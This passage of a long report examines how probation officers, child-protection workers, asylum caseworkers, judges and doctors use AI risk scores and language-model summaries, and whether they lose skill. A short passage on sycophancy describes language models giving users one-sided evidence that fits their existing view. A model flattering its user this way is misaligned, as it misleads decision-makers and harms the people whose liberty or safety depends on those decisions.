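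According to the response, nobody can establish whether the errors changed past advice, because the human judgements behind that advice can't be reconstructed. They would be easier to reconstruct if the service had recorded each staff member's conclusion before showing them the score.

### Catching mistaken scores in Allegheny County

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed when their tool was wrong. They answer a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect, and decide which reports the agency should investigate. The county holds hundreds of pieces of information about the people involved, so it introduced a tool that condenses them into one score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that the score was meant to help when the call left workers unsure. Guidelines strongly encouraged workers to send the families with the highest scores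 for investigation.

A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

These workers had two advantages over the Dutch probation staff. They could look at the family's records and the details of the call, so a low score for a family with a long history might have seemed odd. Also, only some of their scores were wrong, so they could compare those with correct ones. The OXREC's errors had been there from the start, so the Dutch staff had never seen it work properly.

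*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) adds that a larger share of the investigated reports led to services for the family after the tool was introduced. It concludes that workers with the tool did better than people alone or full automation. But this was a comparison over time, so other changes at the agency could explain the increase. The agency also partly decides whether a family receives services, and receiving them doesn't directly show whether a child was safer.

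Workers can also correct a tool that is working as designed. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the county's actual decisions with what would have happened if workers had followed the tool alone. The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. This shows that workers were not just copying the score, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

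### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that a risk tool can improve decisions by these staff comes from a trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills (2025) ran and report in *Better Together?*. Teams of about six social workers, including at least one supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account.

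The teams did not have to use the score, and managers did not monitor whether they did. The teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams had the tool went on to have 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 15 visits for every 100 children instead of 21. The teams seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or investigate children with high scores more often.

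The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When they had the score, they were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The score may have saved them from piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for what had changed. This would be the opposite of what some people worry about, which is that staff stop looking at a case once they have a score. The evidence is only suggestive, because Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words after more general analyses of the notes had found no pattern. The changes were also small, at about 4 percentage points each.

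The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the team noted some uncertainty. Access to the score also greatly reduced investigations of Black children with below-average scores. Teams without the score had investigated these children far more often than other low-scoring children. But the whole sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

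A 29% fall in injuries is surprisingly large for a tool that didn't change the number of investigations. The agency investigated about 30 of every 100 children with or without it. If the score led teams to replace 10 of those 30 children with 10 others, those 10 changes would have to account for all six prevented hospital visits, although 10 average children would have only about two such visits in total. The teams would have had to find children in much greater danger than average. This is possible, because a small number of children suffered much of the harm, but the true effect may well be smaller. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6% to one of about 51%.

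Grimon and Mills also claim that the teams and the tool were complementary. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams with the score did at least as well, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence for augmentation and weaker evidence for complementarity.

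### Do these staff defer more than judges?

The agencies differ in what they ask of staff who depart from a tool, and in what staff can learn from the results.

| Staff | Kept the tool's rating | What a departure requires | What staff can learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in Dane County | 75.5% (69.9% without seeing it) | The judge's own decision | Whether people given a signature bond offend or miss court |
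| US federal probation officers | 89.4% | Supervisor's approval, with written reasons if discretionary | Whether people offend under the supervision they receive |
| Parole officers in Georgia | 74% near the boundaries | The officer's own judgement | Whether people offend under the supervision they receive |
| Dutch probation staff | 78% | Written reasons | Often nothing |
| Child protection teams in Colorado | No recommendation to follow | Nothing | Some later harm, if someone reports the family again |

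These agreement rates don't show that probation or parole officers defer more than judges. Dane County is the only place in the table where researchers know how often the decision-maker would have agreed with the tool without seeing it. The judge there also chose between two kinds of bail, while federal officers had four risk categories. And a judge has to announce a decision even when agreeing with the tool, whereas a federal officer who does nothing leaves the PCRA's category in place, so her agreement may or may not reflect a considered judgement.

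Staff overrode or challenged the tools' scores even when they had to justify doing so. Federal officers overrode the PCRA more than 27,000 times, almost always to raise the risk level, and Allegheny workers challenged mistaken scores even though they needed approval. But requiring approval can discourage some departures from a score more than others. A supervisor who fears blame may readily approve a request to watch someone more closely but hesitate to approve watching them less. That would fit the federal figures, although they don't include requests that supervisors refused or officers never made.

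Learning what happened afterwards gives officers only limited help in judging their overrides. Among the people whom the PCRA rated "low" and federal officers moved to a higher risk level, police arrested only 7% within two years. An officer could easily credit her closer supervision for the other 93%, though most of them might have avoided arrest anyway. Judges have a similar problem with people they detain, because they can't see what those people would have done if released.

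None of these studies tested the effect of workload by giving similar staff different numbers of cases. The Colorado teams had little time, but several people discussed each report, so their results don't show how an officer working alone with a heavy caseload would use a score. But the results show that staff with less independence than judges can benefit from a tool without following it more closely. The Colorado teams were free to ignore the score, knew what it left out, and had helped to design the tool, though the trial can't separate the effects of these conditions. The Dutch staff, by contrast, had been told to take their tool seriously but hadn't learned enough about how it worked to know when to doubt it.

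## What changes when a language model reads and summarises the case?

A risk score reduces a case to a number, but the professional still has the file to read. A language model can condense the file, turning a 50-page asylum interview into one page, or draft the record of a probation appointment. Even if the model gives no score or recommendation, anything it omits or distorts can change the decision of a professional who relies on what the model writes.

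Searching a file carries less of this risk than summarising it. A probation officer who searches case notes for "threats" might find that a colleague once wrote "kicked off at his mum's", and she reads the colleague's own words. With a summary, she reads new text instead of the original note. The immigration law website EIN reports a legal opinion that makes this point about two tools the British government uses in asylum cases. Even the one that works like a search engine writes new text for the official to consider.

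### How a summary can steer a decision

In the earlier bail example, the officer released a man labelled "high risk" because she knew that his sister had taken him in. Suppose a colleague interviews him and the officer reads only a language model's summary of the interview. If the summary doesn't mention the sister, the officer will detain him, even though everything she read was true. She might also have missed the mention of the sister while skimming a long transcript, and Calder and colleagues note that omissions happen without AI too.

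A model can also invent facts. Hertfordshire police tested a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews. Calder and colleagues report that one draft described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview.

Changes in emphasis and wording are harder to spot. Calder and colleagues cite research on care records in which summaries emphasised different things for men and women. They also warn that a model's safeguards may remove swearing from a transcript, even though the exact words could be evidence of an assault or of resisting arrest.

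Fluent prose can suggest connections that nobody made. "He argued with his partner. He missed his appointment" states two facts, but "After arguing with his partner, he missed his appointment" hints that the argument made him miss it. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a workshop in November 2025 where people from policing, government, industry and universities tested AI tools. For video summaries, participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, partly because readers infer things from a story.

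Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An officer who already favours recalling a man to prison might ask for "the evidence that his risk has risen". She may get an accurate list of missed appointments with no mention of his new job. She could have made the same one-sided search by hand, but a list from a machine looks more like a second opinion.

### From a witness interview to a parole hearing

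In an invented case, a woman sees a fight outside a takeaway. She tells a police officer, "I thought he had a knife, but then I saw it was his phone." A passing bus drowns out the second half of the sentence, and the transcription tool leaves it out. A second tool drafts her statement, which reads, "The man was holding what I thought was a knife." She signs it because she did think so at first. The case summary for the prosecutor then states that she saw him holding a knife.

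The prosecutor has to judge whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and now there seems to be. The man was drunk and remembers little. His lawyer thinks the case against him is strong and advises him to plead guilty. He does, so nobody questions the woman in court. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. After a guilty plea, the prosecution may rely on the summary at sentencing. The same account can then enter a probation officer's risk assessment and later influence which prison the man goes to and whether he gets parole.

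Calder and colleagues identify this route as a risk but do not measure how often errors spread this way. Several professionals would have a chance to catch the error, but it is easy to overestimate how much protection they give. Suppose five professionals handle the case and each has a 30% chance of catching the error. If they check independently, it survives 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But if only the first two have access to the recording, and the others see only documents based on it, the error survives 49% of the time (0.7²). If each of those two assumes the other has listened to the recording, and so catches the error only 10% of the time, it survives 81% of the time (0.9²).

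No study described here has measured how often professionals make that assumption, but pairs of students in the flight simulator missed as many failures as students working alone. A participant in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop had the same worry about one officer handing an investigation to another, because the new officer would inherit any error in the summary.

Police have already passed on an AI error without knowing where it came from. Inaccurate intelligence contributed to a 2025 decision to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in England. In a letter quoted by Calder and colleagues, the chief constable of West Midlands Police explained that an erroneous result about a match between West Ham and Maccabi had come from Microsoft's Copilot, not from a Google search as the force had believed.

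If police correct an invented detail before the witness signs her statement, they should still list the faulty draft among the material they disclose, and the defence can then suggest that she changed her story. Hertfordshire's tool saved time for the officers taking statements, but McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that it made more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors, because the police had to disclose every version.

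### Summaries of asylum interviews

*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two AI tools that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted on real cases in 2024. One finds and summarises information about conditions in the claimant's country, and it saved caseworkers an average of 37 minutes per case. The other summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview.

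Caseworkers with interview summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a survey that only 26 of them answered, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information.

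Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound in both groups. The Home Office concludes that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test how caseworkers handle a bad summary.

The pilot was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 13 percentage points, even if reviewers had checked every case, assuming that 80% of decisions were normally sound. Caseworkers told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but Green and Chen's experiments suggest that people may not notice such an influence.

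In April 2026, the Home Office extended the interview tool to all asylum caseworkers. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against these tools, found in its investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the results from the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 are unexplained.

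A summary fails if the specialists judge it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a summary can't fail on this score alone. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The 22% failure rate may therefore not count some summaries with serious omissions. But some summaries may have failed because they were unhelpful, not wrong, and if the specialists concentrated on doubtful summaries, the rate for all summaries could be lower. According to Open Rights Group, the tool uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models might do better.

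The government's main safeguard is that caseworkers must read all the evidence themselves, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

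A caseworker who read the transcript weeks ago could use the summary to refresh her memory, as some in the Home Office pilot did, and then go back to the passages that matter. But the pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time for this reason. The Home Office measured how long caseworkers took, which doesn't show how much of the transcript they read.

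If the Home Office refuses a claim, the appeal may involve another summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases and summarise the parties' evidence, but not to analyse it. They can also use Copilot to check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence. This check could reveal a point the judge forgot to address, unless the summary also left it out.

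### Why a summary is harder to check than a score

A judge who doubts a Public Safety Assessment score can recalculate it from the defendant's record, because there is only one correct total. Two good caseworkers would choose different details from the same interview, so there is no single correct summary to check a language model's version against. The model may also summarise the same interview differently the next day.

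An accuracy rate is less informative for text than for a sum. A participant in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop said that a 95% accurate transcript could get a confession wrong in the other 5%, while an 80% accurate one might only lack the "ums and ahs".

Invented facts are easier to catch than missing ones. If a sentence in the summary links to page 31 of the transcript, a caseworker can check it in seconds. But she has to read all 50 pages to find out what the summary left out, and the summary was supposed to save her that work. The claimant might notice an omission at once. But Illingworth reports that claimants, who can correct the record of their interview, do not get to see the summary, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them about the summary.

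We can roughly estimate how much time it takes to catch a faulty summary. If summaries save 23 minutes per case, they save about 38 hours over 100 cases. Suppose caseworkers spend all that time reading the transcripts as carefully as before. If 22 of the 100 summaries are faulty, and careful reading reveals every fault, each one takes about an hour and three-quarters to find. Many faults would not have changed the decision. But even if only one in ten would have led to a wrong refusal, preventing that refusal would take about 17 hours of work, which seems worthwhile when the claimant could face persecution.

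Checking a sample of summaries takes much less work than checking them all, and it can show how reliable the tool is overall, but it doesn't protect the people whose summaries nobody checked. The Dutch probation service's swapped formulas affected everyone in the same way, so once the service found the mistake, it could correct the calculation for all of them. But finding an omission in one claimant's summary does little to show which other summaries are faulty.

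### Time with the person on probation

Probation officers in England and Wales use a similar tool much more widely. Justice Transcribe records, transcribes and summarises their meetings with people under supervision. It summarised over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and early June 2026. By mid-September the total had passed 1.5 million, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a reported 50% cut in the time officers spend taking notes.

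The gain could be more than administrative. In Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, a probation officer reports finally having time to look at the person in the room, who in turn feels listened to. An officer who is not typing might notice more, such as a man's hesitation when she asks about his former partner. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues caution that, for some officers, taking notes by hand may be part of engaging with the person.

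The official figures do not show how often the summaries are wrong. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that the tool saved about 200,000 hours over 1.2 million meetings, assuming a saving of 10 minutes per meeting. It describes this estimate as illustrative and warns that it does not account for the quality of the summaries. If officers spent four of those 10 minutes checking the text, the saving would fall to 120,000 hours. Listening again to a half-hour meeting would take three times as long as the assumed saving.

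An officer who checks a summary straight after a meeting can compare it with her memory of what the man said, which makes it easier to check than a summary of an asylum interview that someone else conducted. But suppose the man said of his former partner, "She'll get what's coming to her," and the summary records that he "expressed frustration with a past relationship". His officer heard the threat and may not notice how mild the summary is. A colleague deciding six months later whether to recall him to prison has only the summary.

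If the service had kept the recording, a link to it would let the colleague hear his words. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants audio recordings kept so that people can check AI transcripts against them.

### Advice to prosecutors

Some language models also suggest what to do with the case. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a study in a Columbia University law journal, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, would advise on prosecutions. They took 20 real American police reports about shoplifting and drug offences, varied the suspects' names and race, and had the model write more than 140,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly the case favoured filing charges. They also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, ranging from a minor inconsistency to a problem that should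 defeat the case, such as an unconstitutional search or a negative drug test.

The suspect's race made almost no difference, but the model strongly favoured prosecution. The table shows approximate average scores from 0 to 100, calculated from the study's published estimates. Scores above 50 favour filing charges.

| Instructions to the model | Original report | Report with a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
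| Help a prosecutor, brief instructions | 88 | 60 |
| Help a prosecutor, detailed instructions | 81 | 49 |
| Help the defence, brief instructions | 85 | 70 |
| Help the defence, detailed instructions | 74 | 39 |

Minor and moderate flaws lowered the scores by only a few points. Memos written from detailed instructions often mentioned a flaw but still favoured charges. One memo included the fact that a substance had not tested positive for cocaine, but still predicted that the prosecution would go ahead. A busy prosecutor who read only that memo's conclusion would miss the most important fact in the case.

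The defence results are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the defence prompts required a prediction of what the prosecutor was likely to do. A high score might be a fair prediction about a harsh prosecutor. The brief and detailed instructions also defined the scale differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. No human prosecutors assessed the same reports, so the study can't show whether the model was harsher than they would have been.

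In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave three language models descriptions of 1,000 defendants whose later arrests were on record. All three predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, while the predictions of lay people and of COMPAS came close to the true rate. Today's models are far more capable and would probably catch many of the legal flaws, but we cannot infer from this whether they still lean towards the harsher answer.

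Neither study tested whether the advice changes a professional's decision, though the trial of physicians described earlier suggests that it can. Pulvino and colleagues cite one study in which law students became much more productive when they used AI for basic legal tasks. Faster work helps an overloaded prosecutor, but if she uses the tool to spend less time on each case, she is less likely to look for the negative drug test.

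### Draft rulings in California

Two California courts are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that combines several language models to write research memos and draft orders for judges. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026, under a contract worth about $314,000, and that Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement. The courts have used the tool mainly in civil cases so far, but the Los Angeles contract also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people for relief.

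Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, argues that courts need such tools to reduce their backlogs. He accepts that his tool may be biased but says its bias can be tested, which he sees as an advantage over human judges. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

Under one proposal, the tool would draft tentative decisions on claims that racial bias tainted a conviction or sentence. The court says it has not acted on the proposal. One Los Angeles judge feared that courts would treat the draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The experiments on judging guilt described earlier support this worry.

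The Los Angeles court says it is testing the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. This protects the people involved, and it lets the court compare each draft with a ruling that a judge reached without it. To find out whether drafts change rulings, the court would need two groups of judges to decide the same motions, one with the drafts and one without.

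## Do professionals lose skill by working with AI?

A judge who accepts a flawed AI draft of a ruling makes one bad decision. If she spends ten years correcting drafts instead of writing rulings, she may also become worse at deciding cases without a draft. Researchers call this deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool does the work.

To detect deskilling, researchers have to take the AI tool away and compare people's performance with what it was before they had it. Errors made while using the tool don't show a loss of skill, because they can come from overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This was overreliance, because the same readers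 could find many more of those cancers on their own.

### How a skill could fade

Professionals can lose a skill simply by not using it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the software, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks.

A professional may also stop learning from her mistakes. Germenis (2026) notes in *Ontological deskilling* that people who delegate a task lose chances to be corrected as well as to repeat the task. Suppose a probation officer tends to underestimate the risk posed by men with a certain kind of record. If she always sees the tool's score before forming a view, she never makes the low estimates that later events would have shown to be wrong. She may keep this weakness for years without knowing it.

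Trainees may never acquire the skill, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". They may also learn the AI's errors, which a review in the New England Journal of Medicine calls "mis-skilling" (summarised in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*).

The AI company Anthropic tested how using an AI assistant affects learning in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers. All did a basic coding task with access to the web and written instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. According to Scientific American, those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The engineers with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check the assistant's work. The trial covered a single task, so it doesn't show how much they would have learned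 over months.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced AI that marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used it performed without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

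In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. In a trial that compared only the days with and without AI, the AI would have appeared to improve the rate by almost 3 points, even though the doctors had done better before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier randomised trials, making AI look more useful than it was. However, the difference between 25.3% and the original 28.4% could be due to chance.

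The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

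The doctors may also have had an unusually good three months before they began using AI. The rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, but by only 1 and 4 points at the two centres that started at about 22%. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, would produce this pattern. It could also mean that the best performers had the most skill to lose.

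Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had been practising for 27.6 years on average, and it would be surprising if within three months they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could presumably recover faster than one who no longer knows what to look for.

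### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial tested what happened when doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
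|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than at the start, with results adjusted for differences between patients where needed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before AI. The estimated fall in Poland was 31%, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

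Both studies could still be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Finally, the Norwegian trial did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, and the doctors in Poland may have been missing mainly those, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed.

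Other research is more encouraging but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though they might have improved with experience anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

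### Learning from answers and from reasons

Whether people learn from a tool may depend on how much of the work it leaves to them. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in three online experiments with 740 people in total. Participants saw pictures of two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI, and the third tested what they had learned.

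The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 67% has gained 17 of the 50 points she needed for a perfect score, so her gain is 0.34. The table compares the average gains with the same participants' gains on other nutritional facts, where they had no AI and were told only whether their answers were right.

| Help from the AI | Gain while helped | Gain on the later question | Later gain without AI |
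|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reason | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answer and reason, after the participant's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Reason only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the reason on its own helped them learn. A second sample of participants showed the same pattern. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to work out which meal that favours, but she can skip this step if the AI also names the meal.

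In the middle row, answering first didn't help people learn, which is surprising because Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduces overreliance. People did learn when they answered without AI and were then told whether they were right and why, with gains of 0.32 to 0.35 across the experiments. Perhaps being told "not quite" makes people pay attention to the reason, while an AI's suggestion is easier to accept or ignore without much thought.

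Gajos and Mamykina tested each kind of help in a separate experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. The participants were not experts, the AI was always right, and the last question came within minutes. A psychiatrist assessing a dangerous patient might think harder about an AI's reasons than someone comparing two meals.

### Why Go players improved

Professional players of the board game Go made significantly better moves after AI surpassed them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this in a 2023 study that used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became better.

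This shows that experts don't have to get worse when a machine outperforms them. But Go players have unusually good conditions for learning from AI. They study with it between games and then compete without it, so they keep practising the whole skill. They can ask a program to assess any move they made, and they learn the result within hours or days. A probation officer who sees a risk score during every assessment is more like a player who gets the program's advice during every game.

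### Risk decisions about people

It is an open question whether probation officers, social workers and judges lose skill by working with these tools. None of the studies described here measured how well they made decisions on their own, both before they started using a tool and after years of using one.

In some ways, judges and probation staff have less skill to lose than the colonoscopists. Unstructured predictions of reoffending were never very accurate, and most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. Both groups also got little feedback on their predictions. A doctor can learn from a laboratory whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, but Dutch probation staff often never learned whether the people they assessed had reoffended, even before anyone worried about AI.

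But predicting from the recorded facts is only part of their work. An officer also has to notice that a man hesitates when she mentions his former partner, find the old note that explains why, and decide what to ask next. She gets some feedback on these skills during the interview, and they give her the private information a tool lacks. If she starts to treat the interview as a way to fill in the tool's questionnaire, she could lose these skills while her predictions stay just as accurate.

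The Polish results also suggest a problem with trials of risk tools. In the Colorado child protection trial, the same teams assessed some families with a score and others without one. If the teams became less careful when they had no score, the trial would overstate the tool's benefit. It would understate the benefit if the scores also improved how the teams assessed families without them, which was also possible in Dane County. Comparing the cases without a score to similar cases from before the trial would help show which happened.

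### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

Professionals have lost many skills that they no longer need. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* quotes the physician Robert Wachter's response to the Polish study: "So what?" Few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) gives a similar example from the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

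On this view, losing a skill matters only if the tool can fail or if people need the skill to supervise it. We can test the first condition with the colonoscopy figures. Suppose AI reduces a doctor's unaided detection rate by 6 points, and that with AI her rate is 8.1 points higher than before she used it, the gain found in a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If AI is available for a share *a* of her examinations, she finds adenomas more often overall than before when 8.1 × *a* is greater than 6 × (1 − *a*), or when *a* is above 43%. Under these assumptions, her patients are better off on average even if AI is unavailable half the time.

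But if the trials measured that gain against doctors who had already got worse, AI would raise her rate only from 22.4% to 30.5%. That is 2.1 points above her old rate, so AI would have to be available for at least 74% of examinations for her overall rate to match the old one. Few trials have measured whether their doctors had already got worse.

These sums cover a tool that is switched off. A tool that is running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with, because someone has to notice the errors. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, whom Rosenbluth also quotes, argues that AI differs from the stethoscope because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm at one point in time, and its performance can get worse as the world changes.

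Skilled professionals can still supervise AI poorly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors using it could still diagnose sepsis, but they saw one patient at a time, and the extent of the model's errors only became clear from data on thousands of patients.

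Agencies that use risk tools therefore need statistical checks, however skilled their staff are, but those checks can't replace the staff. When a fault affects only some cases, as in Allegheny County, a worker who can read a family's history may notice that a score looks wrong before anyone has enough data to prove it. For people in detention, the outcomes needed for a statistical check may never exist. Even if a tool never had a fault, someone would still have to weigh the harms of each error, a skill the "so what?" argument doesn't cover.

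The physician Grover suggests deciding which skills to let go, which to keep at a safe minimum and which new ones to teach. A probation service could let its officers forget how to add up a risk score by hand, but it would have more reason to protect their ability to interview someone and judge a case from the file.

To find out whether that ability is fading, the service could ask officers to record their own conclusion in a random sample of cases before they see the score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%, it would need nearly 1,400 cases with known outcomes from each period. That is too many for one officer to detect her own decline, but a service with 500 officers would need only three cases from each of them in each period. This would measure their skill, but Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that answering first might not be enough to preserve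 it. Officers would probably also need to hear how their cases turned out.

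## What must the human decider do when rights are at stake?

A probation service could show that its officers are as accurate as ever and still treat people unfairly. In an earlier example, a clerk entered another man's assault conviction on a probationer's record by mistake. Suppose the service's tool puts 95% of people in the right category and the probationer is among the other 5%. The service can defend its error rate, but he wants to know why he has to wear an electronic tag. If his officer tells him that the assault conviction raised his score, he can reply that it isn't his, but if she tells him only that the tool rated him "high risk", he doesn't know which fact to dispute.

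When the state restricts someone's liberty, it owes them more than a method that is accurate on average. A human decider should consider the person's individual case, give them reasons, let them contest those reasons and answer for the result. These duties matter for their own sake, and they also often make decisions more accurate, because the person may know things that nobody recorded.

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined 1,000 people watching a rodeo, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, and a civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet few people think a court should make a randomly chosen spectator pay, since the only evidence against him applies equally to everyone who bought a ticket.

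Predictions are harder to individualise than findings about the past, because nobody can have evidence of what a man has not yet done. Even an officer's hunch about him draws on other people she has known. So considering his case individually can't mean ignoring statistics. At a minimum, the decider must check that the facts about him are true, look for important facts that the risk score leaves out, and decide whether the risk justifies the proposed restriction on him.

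### An officer with 100 scores

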